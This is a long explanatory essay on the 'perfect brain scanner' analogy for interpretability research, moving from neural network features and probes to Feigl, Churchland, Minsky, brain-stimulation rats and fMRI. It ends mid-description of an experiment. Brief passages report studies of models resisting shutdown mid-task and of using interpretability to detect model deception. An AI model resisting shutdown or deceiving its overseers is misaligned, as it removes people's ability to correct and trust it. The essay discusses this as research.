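# The perfect brain scanner analogy and the interpretability of neural networks

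## The imagined scanner and the argument built on it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. An automatic procedure called training adjusts billions of numbers in that arithmetic, a little at a time, until the outputs are good. The resulting network often works very well, but its builders usually cannot explain how. Interpretability research tries to explain what a network does from its internal numbers, in terms people can use.

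The perfect brain scanner analogy is an informal argument for research on the interpretability of neural networks. It starts from an imagined scanner that shows a person every signal in their own brain, in full detail and without delay. Some people consider it obvious that anyone with such a scanner would learn a great deal about their own thinking. Researchers already have this kind of access to neural networks, so, according to the argument, they should use it.

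### A sum under the scanner

Suppose you add 47 and 38 in your head while watching a screen that shows every neuron in your brain as a point of light, bright when the neuron fires. You add 7 and 8, get 15, hold on to the 5, carry the 1, add it to 4 and 3, and arrive at 85. The screen fills with flashes, most of them from things unrelated to arithmetic, such as breathing, sitting upright and hearing traffic. But you know when you carried the 1, so you can mark that moment in the recording. You can then add 47 and 31, which requires no carrying, and look for activity that appeared during the first sum but not the second. After enough such pairs, you might have a list of neurons whose firing correlates with carrying. That would be a real finding, but it would not yet explain how the neurons do the carrying.

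The device is ideal in three ways: it records every neuron, keeps each neuron's signal separate from its neighbours', and works without delay. Because there is no delay, you can match a flash to the step you are taking at that moment. Real scanners lag and are far coarser, although Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* describes a decoder that could reproduce, from brain scans, stories that people had heard or imagined telling.

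The brain on the screen is also your own, so you can give an introspective report, which is what a person (or a model) says about their own current thinking without using outside instruments. You have both the flashes and your experience of the same event, and you can use the experience to label the flashes. To label them, a stranger watching the same screen would have to ask you things like when you carried the 1.

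In Tea and Tortoises' blog post *A Brain Scan Thought Experiment*, you watch a live feed of your own brain. The feed has to include the activity of watching it, then the activity of watching that, apparently without end. The blogger suspects an error somewhere but cannot find it. The regress probably stops early, because you take in only a small part of what is on the screen, so your brain never has to hold a copy of the whole display. Even so, if you watch the feed while doing a sum, the watching gets into the data. You could do the sum first and study a recording later, but then you would lose the live picture.

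### The argument

Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A complete and live view of your own brain would teach you much about your thinking.
2. Researchers already have such a view of artificial neural networks.
3. Whatever makes the view instructive in your own case also holds for a network.
4. So looking inside networks is worthwhile.

The opening premise rests on an intuition that not everyone shares. Robohub's *Could we experience the workings of our own brains* describes nearly the same device, with nanoscale sensors throughout the brain that send readings to a display in real time. The article speculates that this would be fun for a while but add little insight into one's own thought processes. Nobody has run the experiment, so both the premise and this objection are guesses.

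The April 2024 dialogue *Koan: divining alien datastructures from RAM activations* gives a reason for doubt. One of its two speakers denies that recordings of a brain are a good way to gain concepts that people lack, and compares the brain to a pocket calculator. Someone could build a physical simulation that predicts everything the calculator will do, electron by electron, and still not grasp addition, though the speaker concedes that they would need to know some addition to program it. Perfect records can therefore allow perfect prediction without adding any understanding. You could understand the sum under the scanner because you already had the concept of carrying and knew what to look for.

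Another version of the argument does not require the scanned brain to be one's own. In the dialogue *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), Thomas Kwa, who had spent a year on AI alignment theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that neuroscientists expected a technology that measures individual neurons to help their field more than a theoretical breakthrough would. Kwa adds that interpretability already has that technology and lacks only the software. This version is stronger than an appeal to how it would feel to sit in front of the screen, because it relies on what working scientists want. Its weakness is that the word "software" has to cover a lot.

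The best-known related analogy is the "MRI for AI", which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set as the field's goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The essay describes a check-up for finished models that would find tendencies to lie or seek power, openings for misuse, and cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct problems, and scan it again, much as a doctor checks the effect of a drug. Amodei would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, and says Anthropic aims to have interpretability that can reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

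In this analogy, the observer is a doctor and the thing observed is a patient. To read a scan, the doctor relies on knowledge of what healthy and diseased tissue look like, built up over many earlier patients, rather than on shared experience. Doctors are well trained to read the coarse images that hospital MRI produces, whereas researchers have a perfect image of a neural network but still have to learn how to read it.

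### What there is to see in a network

A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which determine how the network turns inputs into outputs and stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input, so they change with each input. Very roughly, weights correspond to the strengths of the connections in a brain, and activations to the firing of neurons.

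A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where each vector gains information from the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may at first contain information about both the animal and the sport. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, later layers may remove the information about the animal.

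Saving all this is easy, but the record is very large. In a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, each token produces 655,360 numbers, and a text of 1,000 tokens, a page or two, produces about 655 million. Someone reading one number a second without stopping would need seven and a half days for a single token and almost 21 years for the text. This counts only one vector per layer and omits the intermediate results inside each layer.

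Most of those numbers mean little on their own. The more useful unit is the feature, a pattern of activations that represents one thing. A feature is often a direction in activation space, where each point is a possible list of activations. Early work on image models gave researchers hope that each feature would match a single neuron. Amodei recalls a neuron that detected cars partly by using other neurons that detected wheels lower in the picture. In language models, a few neurons were that specific, but the vast majority responded to many unrelated words and ideas. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a single concept as usually spread over many activations.

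This arrangement, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, is called superposition. Single neurons therefore take part in many features. For example, the activations of two neurons can be written as a pair, and three features can be given the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2) and C = (−1/2, −√3/2), which are evenly spaced around a circle. Each feature is read by multiplying the activations by its direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), so A reads 1 while B and C both read −1/2. If negative readings count as absent, three features fit into two neurons. When A and B are present together, the activations add up to (1/2, √3/2), and A and B each read 1/2 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as features seldom occur together. The first neuron's activation rises for A, falls for B or C, and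 rises half as much for A and B together as for A alone, so someone watching only that neuron would struggle to say what it represents.

Sparse autoencoders find such directions automatically. Amodei reports that Anthropic used them to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The labels people give features have turned out to be less reliable than they first seemed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, different teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

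A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one chosen property from a network's activations, such as whether the sentence being processed is false. In its simplest form it computes a score s = w·a + b, where a is the vector of activations and the researcher has fitted w and b on examples with known answers. A positive score counts as yes. If the probe does well on new examples, the information is present in the activations, though the network may not use it.

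To find out what the network uses, researchers run interventions, in which they change an internal value and see how the output changes. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described one kind to Rob Wiblin in July 2025. Researchers ask a model which sport Babe Ruth plays, but replace the activations in one chunk of the network with those it had when the question was about Michael Jordan. If the answer switches from baseball to basketball, that chunk carries the knowledge. With enough of these experiments, researchers can work out a circuit, which is a set of features and the connections between them that carry out one step of a computation. In Amodei's example, the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with one for "capital" activates one for Austin.

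Interventions can mislead people too. Nanda told Wiblin about an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the researchers seemed to have replaced one stored fact with another. They may instead have added a new, much stronger association that drowned out the old one. Later work suggested they had, since the edited model would also give Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace after a passing mention of the Eiffel Tower.

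### Where scanner and network differ

The claim that researchers already have the view is the safest of the four steps. In the conversation with Wiblin, Nanda compared access to a network to knowing the activity of every neuron in a human brain and all the connections between them. It is harder to tell whether the view is instructive for the same reasons, because the two situations differ in several ways.

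| | Perfect scanner on your own brain | Artificial neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer sees | Every signal | Every activation, and every weight too |
| Delay in measuring | None, by assumption | None that matters |
| Pausing and copying | Impossible | Routine |
| Repeating the same thought | Never exactly, since the brain has changed | Exactly, as often as one likes |
| Editing a single signal | Not part of the device | Routine |
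| Who observes | The thinker | Somebody else |
| Inner experience to label the record with | Yes | None |

In several of these rows, the network is easier to study. If you add 47 and 38 a second time, you remember the answer, so the second recording shows a different process. A researcher can give a network the same sum a thousand times, switch off a different activation on each run, and note which runs give a wrong answer. Wiblin's guest regards this as one of the great advantages over neuroscience, where nobody can rerun a brain in identical conditions with one neuron altered. The imagined scanner only lets you watch, so in this respect researchers have better access to networks than the thought experiment gives you to your own brain.

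In the last two rows, the imagined scanner has the advantage. You could find the cells for carrying because you knew from your own experience when you carried. Researchers have no inner experience of a network with which to label its record. They do know what text went in and what came out, and they can sort thousands of inputs by topic to see which activations go with which topic. But this labels only the two ends of the computation, not the steps between them. It also depends on somebody having thought of the right topics, so it works best if the network's concepts are human-readable, meaning that a person already has them or could learn them from an explanation or examples.

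How much the network researcher loses here depends on how accurate the labels from experience are. If people are often wrong about the steps of their own thinking, the scanner's advantage is smaller than it seems.

The row on delay also needs a qualification. A computer can save activations as soon as it computes them, but understanding them can take years. Amodei dates Anthropic's work on language models to 2021 and describes a period in which superposition blocked progress. By 2025 researchers had found, by hand, a small number of circuits out of what Amodei expects to be millions. In the example of the sum done under the scanner, the live picture was valuable because you could make sense of it immediately, and it would lose most of that value if it took years to interpret.

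Keller and Eisenmann explain the gap with three levels of analysis proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Engineers understand a language model's hardware and matrix arithmetic, and they chose its training objective, which is mainly to predict the next token. They don't know the procedure the network learned. The perfect scanner would leave you in a similar position, because it would show you the physical level flawlessly but you would still have to work out the procedure.

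### What "worthwhile" can mean

The conclusion that looking inside networks is worthwhile can mean that understanding a network is possible, that the understanding would be informative, or that the work deserves priority among the ways of making AI safe. These claims differ greatly in strength, and the scanner analogy bears on each differently.

The scanner analogy does fairly little to show that understanding neural networks is possible. Having all the data removes one obstacle, but people may still be unable to make sense of them. Better evidence is that researchers have already understood parts of some networks. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah, a pioneer of the field, reports that once researchers know what the neurons do, they can begin to read algorithms off the weights, and that this already works for large chunks of some networks.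 *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, a reply to the calculator dialogue, offers physics as a precedent. It treats nature as a very alien machine, much of which physicists worked out by patching and testing imperfect models. Between 1900 and 1925 they used a quantum theory that everyone admitted made no sense, and it led to one that did. A commenter under the post objects that physics was an unusually easy case because its parts combine in orderly ways, whereas biologists understand single neurons well and groups of neurons badly. The precedent is much less encouraging if networks are more like brains than physics in this respect.

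The scanner analogy is most persuasive as an argument that looking inside a system would add something to what its behaviour already shows. Deception is the clearest case. Amodei says that questioning a model about its honesty is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. One can learn something from how they answer, but it would be unwise to rely on it. Even incomplete internal evidence would help, though it would not settle the matter because, as Wiblin put it to Nanda, the deception could be in the tenth or hundredth of the model that nobody understands.

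How much priority interpretability deserves also depends on what else researchers could do with their time. Amodei sees a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of AI systems, and wants companies, academics and governments to put much more into interpretability. According to the summary of the Wiblin interview, Nanda used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, but now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one, and thinks the field is probably too popular relative to other safety research.

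Nanda's own team, for example, investigated reports that models had resisted being shut down in the middle of a task. The team wanted to know whether this was a drive for self-preservation. They started with their simplest method, reading the reasoning the model wrote out before acting. The model seemed confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that the shutdown came first, the resistance fell to zero. They ended the project there, without using their interpretability tools.

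## What philosophers and Minsky said one would see in one's own brain

The philosopher Herbert Feigl described a version of the perfect scanner, which he called an autocerebroscope, in his 1958 essay *The "Mental" and the "Physical"*, republished with a postscript in 1967. He used it to ask whether a feeling and the brain activity that goes with it are one thing or two, rather than to learn how thinking works. The user attends to a feeling, such as growing anger, while watching a hugely magnified picture of the currents in their own brain on a projection screen. Feigl based the idea on the fluoroscope, an X-ray machine that lets people watch their own hearts beat.

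### Matching a feeling to a picture

The user of the autocerebroscope compares their experience with the brain activity on the screen as both unfold. When the user's anger grows, some of the activity should grow with it. When a melody the user is listening to gets louder or speeds up, some activity should grow or speed up too. Feigl assumed what philosophers call isomorphism, that each element of an experience and each relation between elements has exactly one counterpart in the brain. Experiments by Adrian and McCulloch gave him some early evidence for this, because they seemed to show that electrical activity at the back of the brain reproduces the shapes people see.

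Feigl would have taken such matches as support for the identity theory, which holds that the anger and the brain process are a single event that the person knows in two ways, by feeling it and by observing it. He thought no conceivable evidence could be more direct. But the same matches would also fit parallelism, the view that mental and physical events are separate and always run in step. Feigl conceded that no experiment could decide between the two views, so even perfect matches would not settle the question he had imagined the device to address. He preferred identity partly because it is simpler.

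The autocerebroscope would still produce a useful table of which experiences go with which brain processes. Feigl points out that a scientist with a complete table could reliably tell from other people's brains alone what they were experiencing. In everyday life nobody knows these correlations, so people have to judge one another's feelings from behaviour.

Feigl thought introspection could not supply the brain side of the table, because it is much cruder than observation with instruments. He compared someone introspecting to a man lost in a jungle, who sees the nearby trees but cannot tell where he is, while a mapmaker in a balloon can locate the spot exactly. He also suggested why a complicated brain process might feel simple. One area of the brain may scan another and detect only the gross features of the activity there, so that the firing of a great many neurons is experienced as a uniform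 patch of green.

In another of his thought experiments, neuroscientists can describe every possible brain state by a short list of numbers, and children learn to use these lists as names for their moods. A child might say "17-9-6-53-12" where other children would say that they were tense and impatient but hopeful. The child would be speaking the language of neurophysiology without knowing it, and might later find the science easier to learn. But the child would not learn from the numbers where in the brain the state occurs or how the neurons involved are connected, because the numbers only rename what introspection already provides.

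Feigl's examples are mostly feelings and perceptions, whose strength rises and falls. Rorty (1965) defended a related theory but restricted it to sensations, because thoughts would raise many separate problems about meaning. A sum done in the head is a thought, and it is much harder to match to a picture than anger is. If you learned your tables well, the answer to 7 + 8 simply arrives, so there is no gradual change to look for on the screen, only the moments before and after the answer. The autocerebroscope is therefore least helpful to someone who wants to understand their own reasoning.

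### Learning to notice brain states

Paul Churchland's *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985) suggests that people might eventually observe their own brain states without the screen that Feigl's user needs. In Churchland's view, someone who had mastered a mature neuroscience could recognise the states they introspect as brain states. They might notice the dopamine level in their limbic system, or how fast the neurons in a particular pathway were firing, as readily as other people notice that they are nervous.

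Churchland's argument starts from trained perception. A child hears a symphony as a single stream of sound. Forty years later, the same person conducts it and hears separate chords supporting a melody. A wine taster who knows some chemistry can divide red wine into fifteen or twenty components, including tannin, sugars and acid, and estimate how much of each is present. An astronomer who once saw the night sky as a speckled black dome now sees, with the naked eye, nearby planets, giant stars much farther away and perhaps another galaxy. These experts have the same sense organs as beginners, but they have learned a set of concepts and practiced enough to apply them without stopping to reason.

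Churchland thinks introspection works the same way. People slowly learn to tell their own mental states apart, mostly by the distinctions their language already makes. A richer vocabulary from neuroscience should then let them notice more.

Churchland tests the idea on Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has always lived in a black and white room. Jackson argued that she could not know what seeing red is like, so the physical facts must leave something out. Churchland proposes showing her something red and asking what is happening in her brain. If she had learned to describe her sensations in neural terms, she might correctly answer that a certain network was firing at 90 hertz, "the kind a tomato would cause".

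Skilled musicians can do something similar. Given only the name of an unusual chord, such as an F-sharp ninth with an added thirteenth, they can work out how it should sound and then pick it out from three or four that someone plays. Colours may also be combinations, as chords are. In Edwin Land's theory, the visual system represents each colour by three values, one for each of three critical wavelengths. In a later article, Churchland suggested that a particular pink might consist of activity at 95, 80 and 80 hertz in three channels.

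Pete Mandik, in *The Introspectibility of Brain States as Such* (2006), explains when this would count as noticing a brain state rather than inferring it. If you see steam over a cup and conclude that the coffee is hot, you have inferred the heat. But if, after enough practice, the sight of steam makes you think "hot" with no reasoning in between, on Churchland's account you see the heat. Knowledge alone is not enough for this, since you can know that a speck on the horizon is a horse and still see only a speck.

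Mandik also describes replacing a thermometer's scale in degrees with one in millimetres. The mercury behaves as before, but the instrument now measures the height of its own column. Similarly, a sensation carries information about itself as well as about the world, and a person with the right concepts could learn to read it. The new scale can be wrong, for example by reading 3 millimetres when the column is 3.5 millimetres high.

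One objection is that experience is transparent. When you examine your experience of a blue square on a wall, you seem to find only blueness and squareness, which belong to the square, and nothing that belongs to your brain. Mandik replies that this is a matter of habit. Children learn words for coloured things long before they learn that there are colour sensations, if they ever do, so people naturally read their sensations as being about the outside world. It would be odd if nobody could learn to read them differently, just as it would be odd if nobody could put a new scale on a thermometer.

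The reply works for states that affect experience. But if two dopamine levels feel exactly the same, learning neuroscience will not enable you to tell them apart by introspection, just as a new scale cannot make a thermometer measure humidity, because the mercury carries no information about it. Many of the cases Mandik quotes from Churchland's earlier work concern sense organs and nerve endings. For example, a person who has learned the neuroscience perceives dizziness after spinning as fluid still moving in the inner ear, and pins and needles as nerve endings short of oxygen. These cases are plausible, but they are very different from perceiving the steps of a calculation.

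Other critics object to the comparison with perception. *Introspecting brain*, which discusses Feigl, Feyerabend, Rorty and Churchland together, argues that people do not perceive even ordinary objects directly, so the analogy gives no reason to expect them to perceive their brains directly. Sydney Shoemaker's *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection* grants that people might learn to report dopamine levels, but only "in a quasi-introspective way". Laurence BonJour extends the arguments about Mary from sensations to the content of thoughts. If he is right, a complete physical account of a person's brain would leave out what the person was thinking about, as well as what red looked like to them.

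For someone who wants to know what the scanner would teach, whether Churchland's trainee would report their brain states correctly matters much more than whether they would perceive them directly. The trainee would need some way to check their reports. A music student can check a guess at a chord by playing its notes one at a time, but someone learning to feel their dopamine level would need an instrument that shows the true value. The perfect scanner would show the true value of every signal in the brain, so it could provide the feedback needed for the training Churchland proposes, even if people no longer had to look at the screen once trained.

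### Signals without a theory

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, doubted that people would learn much from watching their own brains. In *In-Sight*, a one-page section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he asks whether the signals in your brain would make any sense to you if you could watch them as you walk and talk. He points to biofeedback, in which people see or hear signals from their own bodies. It often helps them control muscles and glands that normally work unconsciously, but it never shows them how the hidden circuits work. Scientists who record from brains have learned a good deal about nervous systems, but Minsky maintains that their insights never came from observation alone, because using data requires "at least the beginnings of some theory or hypothesis".

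He adds that seeing everything might make understanding harder, because there would be too much to interpret. This is less of a problem if you have a specific question in mind. Suppose you are looking for neurons that fire when you carry a 1, and your brain has 86 billion neurons, a common estimate. Suppose also that a neuron unconnected to arithmetic is as likely to be active as silent during each sum. You do 30 sums, half of which require carrying. The chance that such a neuron is active in the 15 sums with carrying and silent in the other 15 is 1 in 2³⁰, or about 1 in 1.07 billion, so around 80 neurons in the whole brain will match by luck. Ten more sums bring the expected number below 0.1, which is enough to make the amount of data manageable.

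The same recording is close to useless to someone who has no question in mind. There are 2⁴⁰ ways, more than a trillion, to divide 40 sums into those when a neuron was active and those when it was silent. Every neuron's record matches one of these divisions perfectly, so every neuron will appear to stand for something. One needs the idea of carrying to know which division is worth looking for.

The calculation makes the scanner look more useful than it would be, because real neurons don't behave like tossed coins. Sums with carrying take longer, feel harder and require you to hold an extra digit in mind. Neurons that respond to effort or memory would therefore remain candidates after any number of repetitions, because their connection with carrying is real and not luck. You could rule out some of them by using equally hard sums without a carry, but only if you already suspected that effort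 was the problem.

This is an instance of Minsky's deepest objection, that people can't observe the causes and functions of what they observe. Suppose one neuron always fires just before you carry a digit. It may help to produce the carry, or some third neuron may drive both. A perfect scanner would show the third neuron too, but not whether it is the cause. To find out, you would have to intervene, for instance by silencing the first neuron, which the scanner cannot do.

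Minsky's remaining reason for thinking that a mind would be bad at looking inside itself is the way brains are built. He thinks each brain contains hundreds of kinds of computers, which evolved over hundreds of millions of years and almost certainly use different forms of representation. For example, the part that distinguishes voices from other sounds shares no code with the part that distinguishes faces from other objects. If one part could send a query to an unrelated part, the second could not interpret it as a query, and the first could not interpret the reply.

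The scanner avoids part of this problem because it doesn't rely on one region of the brain to get information from another. It shows every signal as a point of light. But a flash in a region that processes voices looks the same as a flash in a region that processes faces, and may mean something completely different. You would have to work out what the flashes mean separately for each region, and doing so for one might not help much with the next.

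In *Could we experience the workings of our own brains?*, a February 2013 post on his blog, the roboticist Alan Winfield describes what such a set of keys might look like. He imagines a device called the iBrain, and expects its raw display to be a bewildering cloud of colours. But he assumes that by the time anyone can safely put millions of sensors into a brain, scientists will also have worked out its major structures. The iBrain could then overlay a map of them, with the main pathways highlighted, as on a street map. You could zoom in on one region while listening to Bach and, Winfield hopes, "just perhaps, experience the connection between brain and thought".

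One of Winfield's readers raised the problem of regress, since watching one's own brain is itself brain activity. Winfield replied, among other things, that people can already hold a conversation while imagining how they look from across the room. This seems to resolve the paradox, but it doesn't show that the device would explain anything. A live traffic map shows where cars are and how fast they are moving, but not why people are driving or what is in the vans. Similarly, Winfield's map would show which brain regions are involved in hearing Bach and in what order, but a further theory would be needed to explain what each region does with the music.

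### Whether the theory or the view comes first

Churchland expects something close to a revelation for a person who has already learned a completed neuroscience and practised using it, while Minsky expects bewilderment for a person given only the signals. They could both be right, because what a person sees depends on the concepts they bring. Winfield imagines both situations, first the cloud of colours and then the map, and gives much the same answers.

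The optimistic premise of the scanner analogy is that access to the signals would produce understanding. Churchland's argument is not enough to support this, because he thinks understanding has to come first to make the access worthwhile. He considers learning the necessary science little to ask. That may well be true of an existing science, but this one has yet to be created, so the first people to use a perfect scanner would be like the child at the symphony, without the knowledge to understand what they perceived.

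They would still learn something. Churchland says that frameworks such as those of music and astronomy took many generations to piece together. Astronomers built theirs by guessing, looking at the sky, and guessing again when they turned out to be wrong. A perfect scanner would make each round much faster, because you could check an idea about the brain as soon as you had it.

Minsky's wording allows for this. He asks only for the beginnings of a theory, and most people have those. You know that you carried a 1, briefly held on to a 5, and heard a car go by in the meantime. Each is a hypothesis you could check against the recording. His stronger claim, that insight has never come from observation alone, is hard to test, because anyone who makes a discovery must have had some expectations, if only about where to look. The claim is a weak argument against building the scanner, though it is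 a good one against staring at the screen and waiting for it to make sense.

### What the scanner adds to introspection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a way of learning about your own current or very recent mental states. Most philosophers think that nobody else can learn about your mind in this way. You can also learn about it as an outsider would, for instance by examining a record of your brain activity. The perfect scanner pairs each introspective report with the matching part of that record.

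These pairs are only as reliable as the reports in them. Few philosophers now believe that people are infallible about their own current experience, but most of the doubters still assume that careful introspection gets at least the broad outlines right. Churchland, for example, considers introspection about as accurate as the senses. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, thinks even the doubters trust introspection too much.

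Some reports about the mind may not come from looking inward. Schwitzgebel's *Introspection, What?* includes a theory that people largely infer their mental states from their own behaviour, with the help of everyday psychology. When you add 47 and 38 and say that you carried the 1, you may be describing the method you learned at school because that method gives 85.

Whether the scanner could correct such mistakes depends on what kind they are. If you misjudge the moment of carrying by half a second, sometimes early and sometimes late, the errors will mostly cancel out over several hundred sums. But if you are always half a second late, you will attach the label "carrying" to whatever your brain does half a second afterwards. It would be worse if you never carried and only believed that you did, because you would find the neurons behind the belief and mistake them for the ones that do the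 arithmetic.

To catch errors of this sort, you need evidence that comes from neither the report nor the record. You could do some of the sums on paper and write down the small 1 each time you carry, which marks the moment without any introspection. If the same pattern of activity appears whenever you write the 1, and also during most of the sums in which you say you carried in your head, you have some reason to trust it as a sign of carrying. If the pattern is missing when you next report carrying, you have grounds for doubt that introspection alone would never have given you. Your report could still be correct, since you may carry one way on paper and another way in your head.

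The scanner would not supply a concept you lack. If your brain adds numbers by a method that no school teaches, you would have no names for its steps and could not mark where they occur in the recording. The recording would contain the whole process, but you could look at it without recognising it.

A researcher studying an artificial network has no introspective reports of their own to draw on. The closest parallel in this literature is a Martian in Feigl's 1967 postscript, who may share none of our sensations or emotions and does not know what colours look like or what grief feels like. Feigl maintains that this Martian, given enough time and intelligence, could still explain everything humans do. Shared experience would make the work much quicker, as his colleague Paul Meehl had argued. In the original essay, Feigl says that having had an experience oneself helps in discovering explanations,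 rather than in justifying them afterwards.

If he is right, the lack of inner experience slows network researchers down but does not prevent them from finding an explanation. Feigl's Martian, however, starts with a complete physics and unlimited patience, and explains behaviour from the smallest particles upwards. The Martian could end up like someone who simulates the pocket calculator electron by electron and predicts its behaviour perfectly without understanding addition.

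## Living brains read with crude instruments

Neuroscientists have spent decades stimulating and recording living brains with instruments much cruder than a perfect scanner. An electrode affects one small region at a time, and a brain scan averages over about a million cells at each point. If researchers learned a lot with these instruments, one might expect them to learn far more from complete access to a neural network.

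### Rats that stimulated their own brains

One of the most famous discoveries in this field began by accident. *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan report from the mid-1960s, describes an experiment by James Olds in late 1953, in which a rat with an electrode in its brain wandered around an enclosure about five feet square. Olds more or less expected the current to be unpleasant, as other researchers had found earlier that year. He switched it on whenever the rat approached one corner, and the rat kept going back there. Soon he could steer the rat in any direction by stimulating its brain each time it took a step the right way.

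In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner let rats deliver current to their own brains by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour. The researchers recorded whether the rat pressed it at least once in each 30-second interval. If a rat pressed more while the lever worked, they counted the electrode's location as rewarding, and if it pressed less, as punishing. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed regularly for long periods with no reward except the current.

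*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports later experiments in which a rat that got no reward stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal stimulated a rewarding location in the brain, the rate rose to at least 200 an hour, and in the best locations to as many as 7,000. One rat kept up more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, and they endured far more pain for the stimulation than rats that had not eaten for a day endured for food.

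These results contradicted a leading theory of reward, which held that hunger and injury heavily stimulate the brain and that a reward is whatever reduces this stimulation. Adding stimulation should therefore never be rewarding, yet the rats worked hard to add it. Olds showed that the theory was wrong on this point without needing to know what any single neuron was doing.

The method also revealed some structure within the reward system. In some locations, rats pressed more when they were hungry, and in others, castrated rats pressed more after an injection of testosterone. Across 16 rats, the locations where testosterone raised the rate tended to be those where hunger lowered it, so Olds concluded that the brain has partly separate reward systems for food and sex.

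But the experiments did not show what the current felt like, or whether it felt like anything. Olds first took the lever pressing as a sign of pleasure. According to *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*, later researchers argued that the pressing shows "wanting", which need not involve "liking". Pressing a lever measures only how hard an animal will work for something. To measure liking, researchers put sugar solution in a rat's mouth and watch for reactions such as rhythmic tongue movements. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* attributes liking to a small, fragile circuit that does not include the large dopamine system behind wanting. People with electrodes in their brains could have described the difference, but the Michigan report found few such descriptions. Those few included "extreme euphoria" from electrodes that doctors believed were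 in the most rewarding pathways.

Olds could not tell which cells were responsible either. The current excited neurons out to at least half a millimetre from the electrode's tip. A sphere of that radius contains thousands of neurons, along with fibres passing through from elsewhere. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* points out that nobody definitively verified the position of the electrode in the first rat. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a 2022 review, still treats which neurons carry the rewarding effect as an open question.

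But unlike the perfect scanner, the electrode could change the brain's activity, so Olds could be confident that the current kept the rats pressing the lever.

### What a brain scan measures

The nearest real equivalent to the imagined scanner is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which can show activity across the whole brain while a person thinks. It detects changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. When neurons in a region become more active, nearby blood vessels supply more oxygen-rich blood.

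Blood flow responds slowly to brain activity. In *Reading Minds (Almost)*, d'Oleire Uquillas explains that the signal peaks several seconds after a person sees something and can take up to 20 seconds to fade completely. In *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*, Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues (2021) describe experiments that took one image every two seconds and shifted the recordings by six seconds to allow for the delay. If you took three seconds to add 47 and 38, you would finish well before the signal from carrying the 1 peaked, and that signal would overlap with the signals from everything else you did in those three seconds.

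The image consists of small boxes called voxels, each with a single value. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* puts the number of cells in a voxel at about a million. Cortese and colleagues' voxels measured 3 by 3 by 3.5 millimetres, so a 1.2-litre brain would contain about 38,000 of them. With 86 billion neurons in the brain, each voxel would hold a little over two million on average, though some parts of the brain are much more densely packed than others.

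A single value for so many neurons hides most of what they do. If half of them became more active and half less active, the value might hardly change. But researchers can recover some of the lost detail by combining many voxels, which can reveal a pattern too faint to see in any one of them. If someone is looking at stripes that tilt either left or right, and a voxel's average response differs between the two by only a fifth of its random variation, a guess based on that voxel would be right about 54% of the time. With 239 such voxels and independent noise, the guess would be right about 94% of the time. In real brains, voxels share some of their noise, so the improvement is smaller.

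### Producing a pattern without knowing what it means

In neurofeedback, people see or hear a signal from their own brain as they try to change it. *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation* (Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues, 2011) used a form of it to test whether the early visual areas of an adult brain, V1 and V2, can still change enough to improve performance on a particular visual task.

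They began by testing ten people on patches of stripes at three angles, 10, 70 and 130 degrees, partly hidden by visual noise. The participants then looked at the stripes in a scanner, and the researchers trained a decoder to recognise each angle from the activity in V1 and V2. The decoder works much like a probe on a neural network, but it computes a separate score sₖ for each angle k and then converts the three scores into probabilities:

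pₖ = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))

If all three scores are equal, each angle gets a probability of one third. If one angle scores 1 and the others score 0, that angle gets about 58%.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of the angles as a target, without telling them that there was a target. For the next five or ten days the participants saw no stripes like those in the tests. The researchers asked them to "somehow regulate" activity at the back of the brain to make a green disc as large as possible. The disc appeared six seconds later, and its size represented the probability that the decoder gave to the target angle. Participants earned a larger bonus for a larger average disc.

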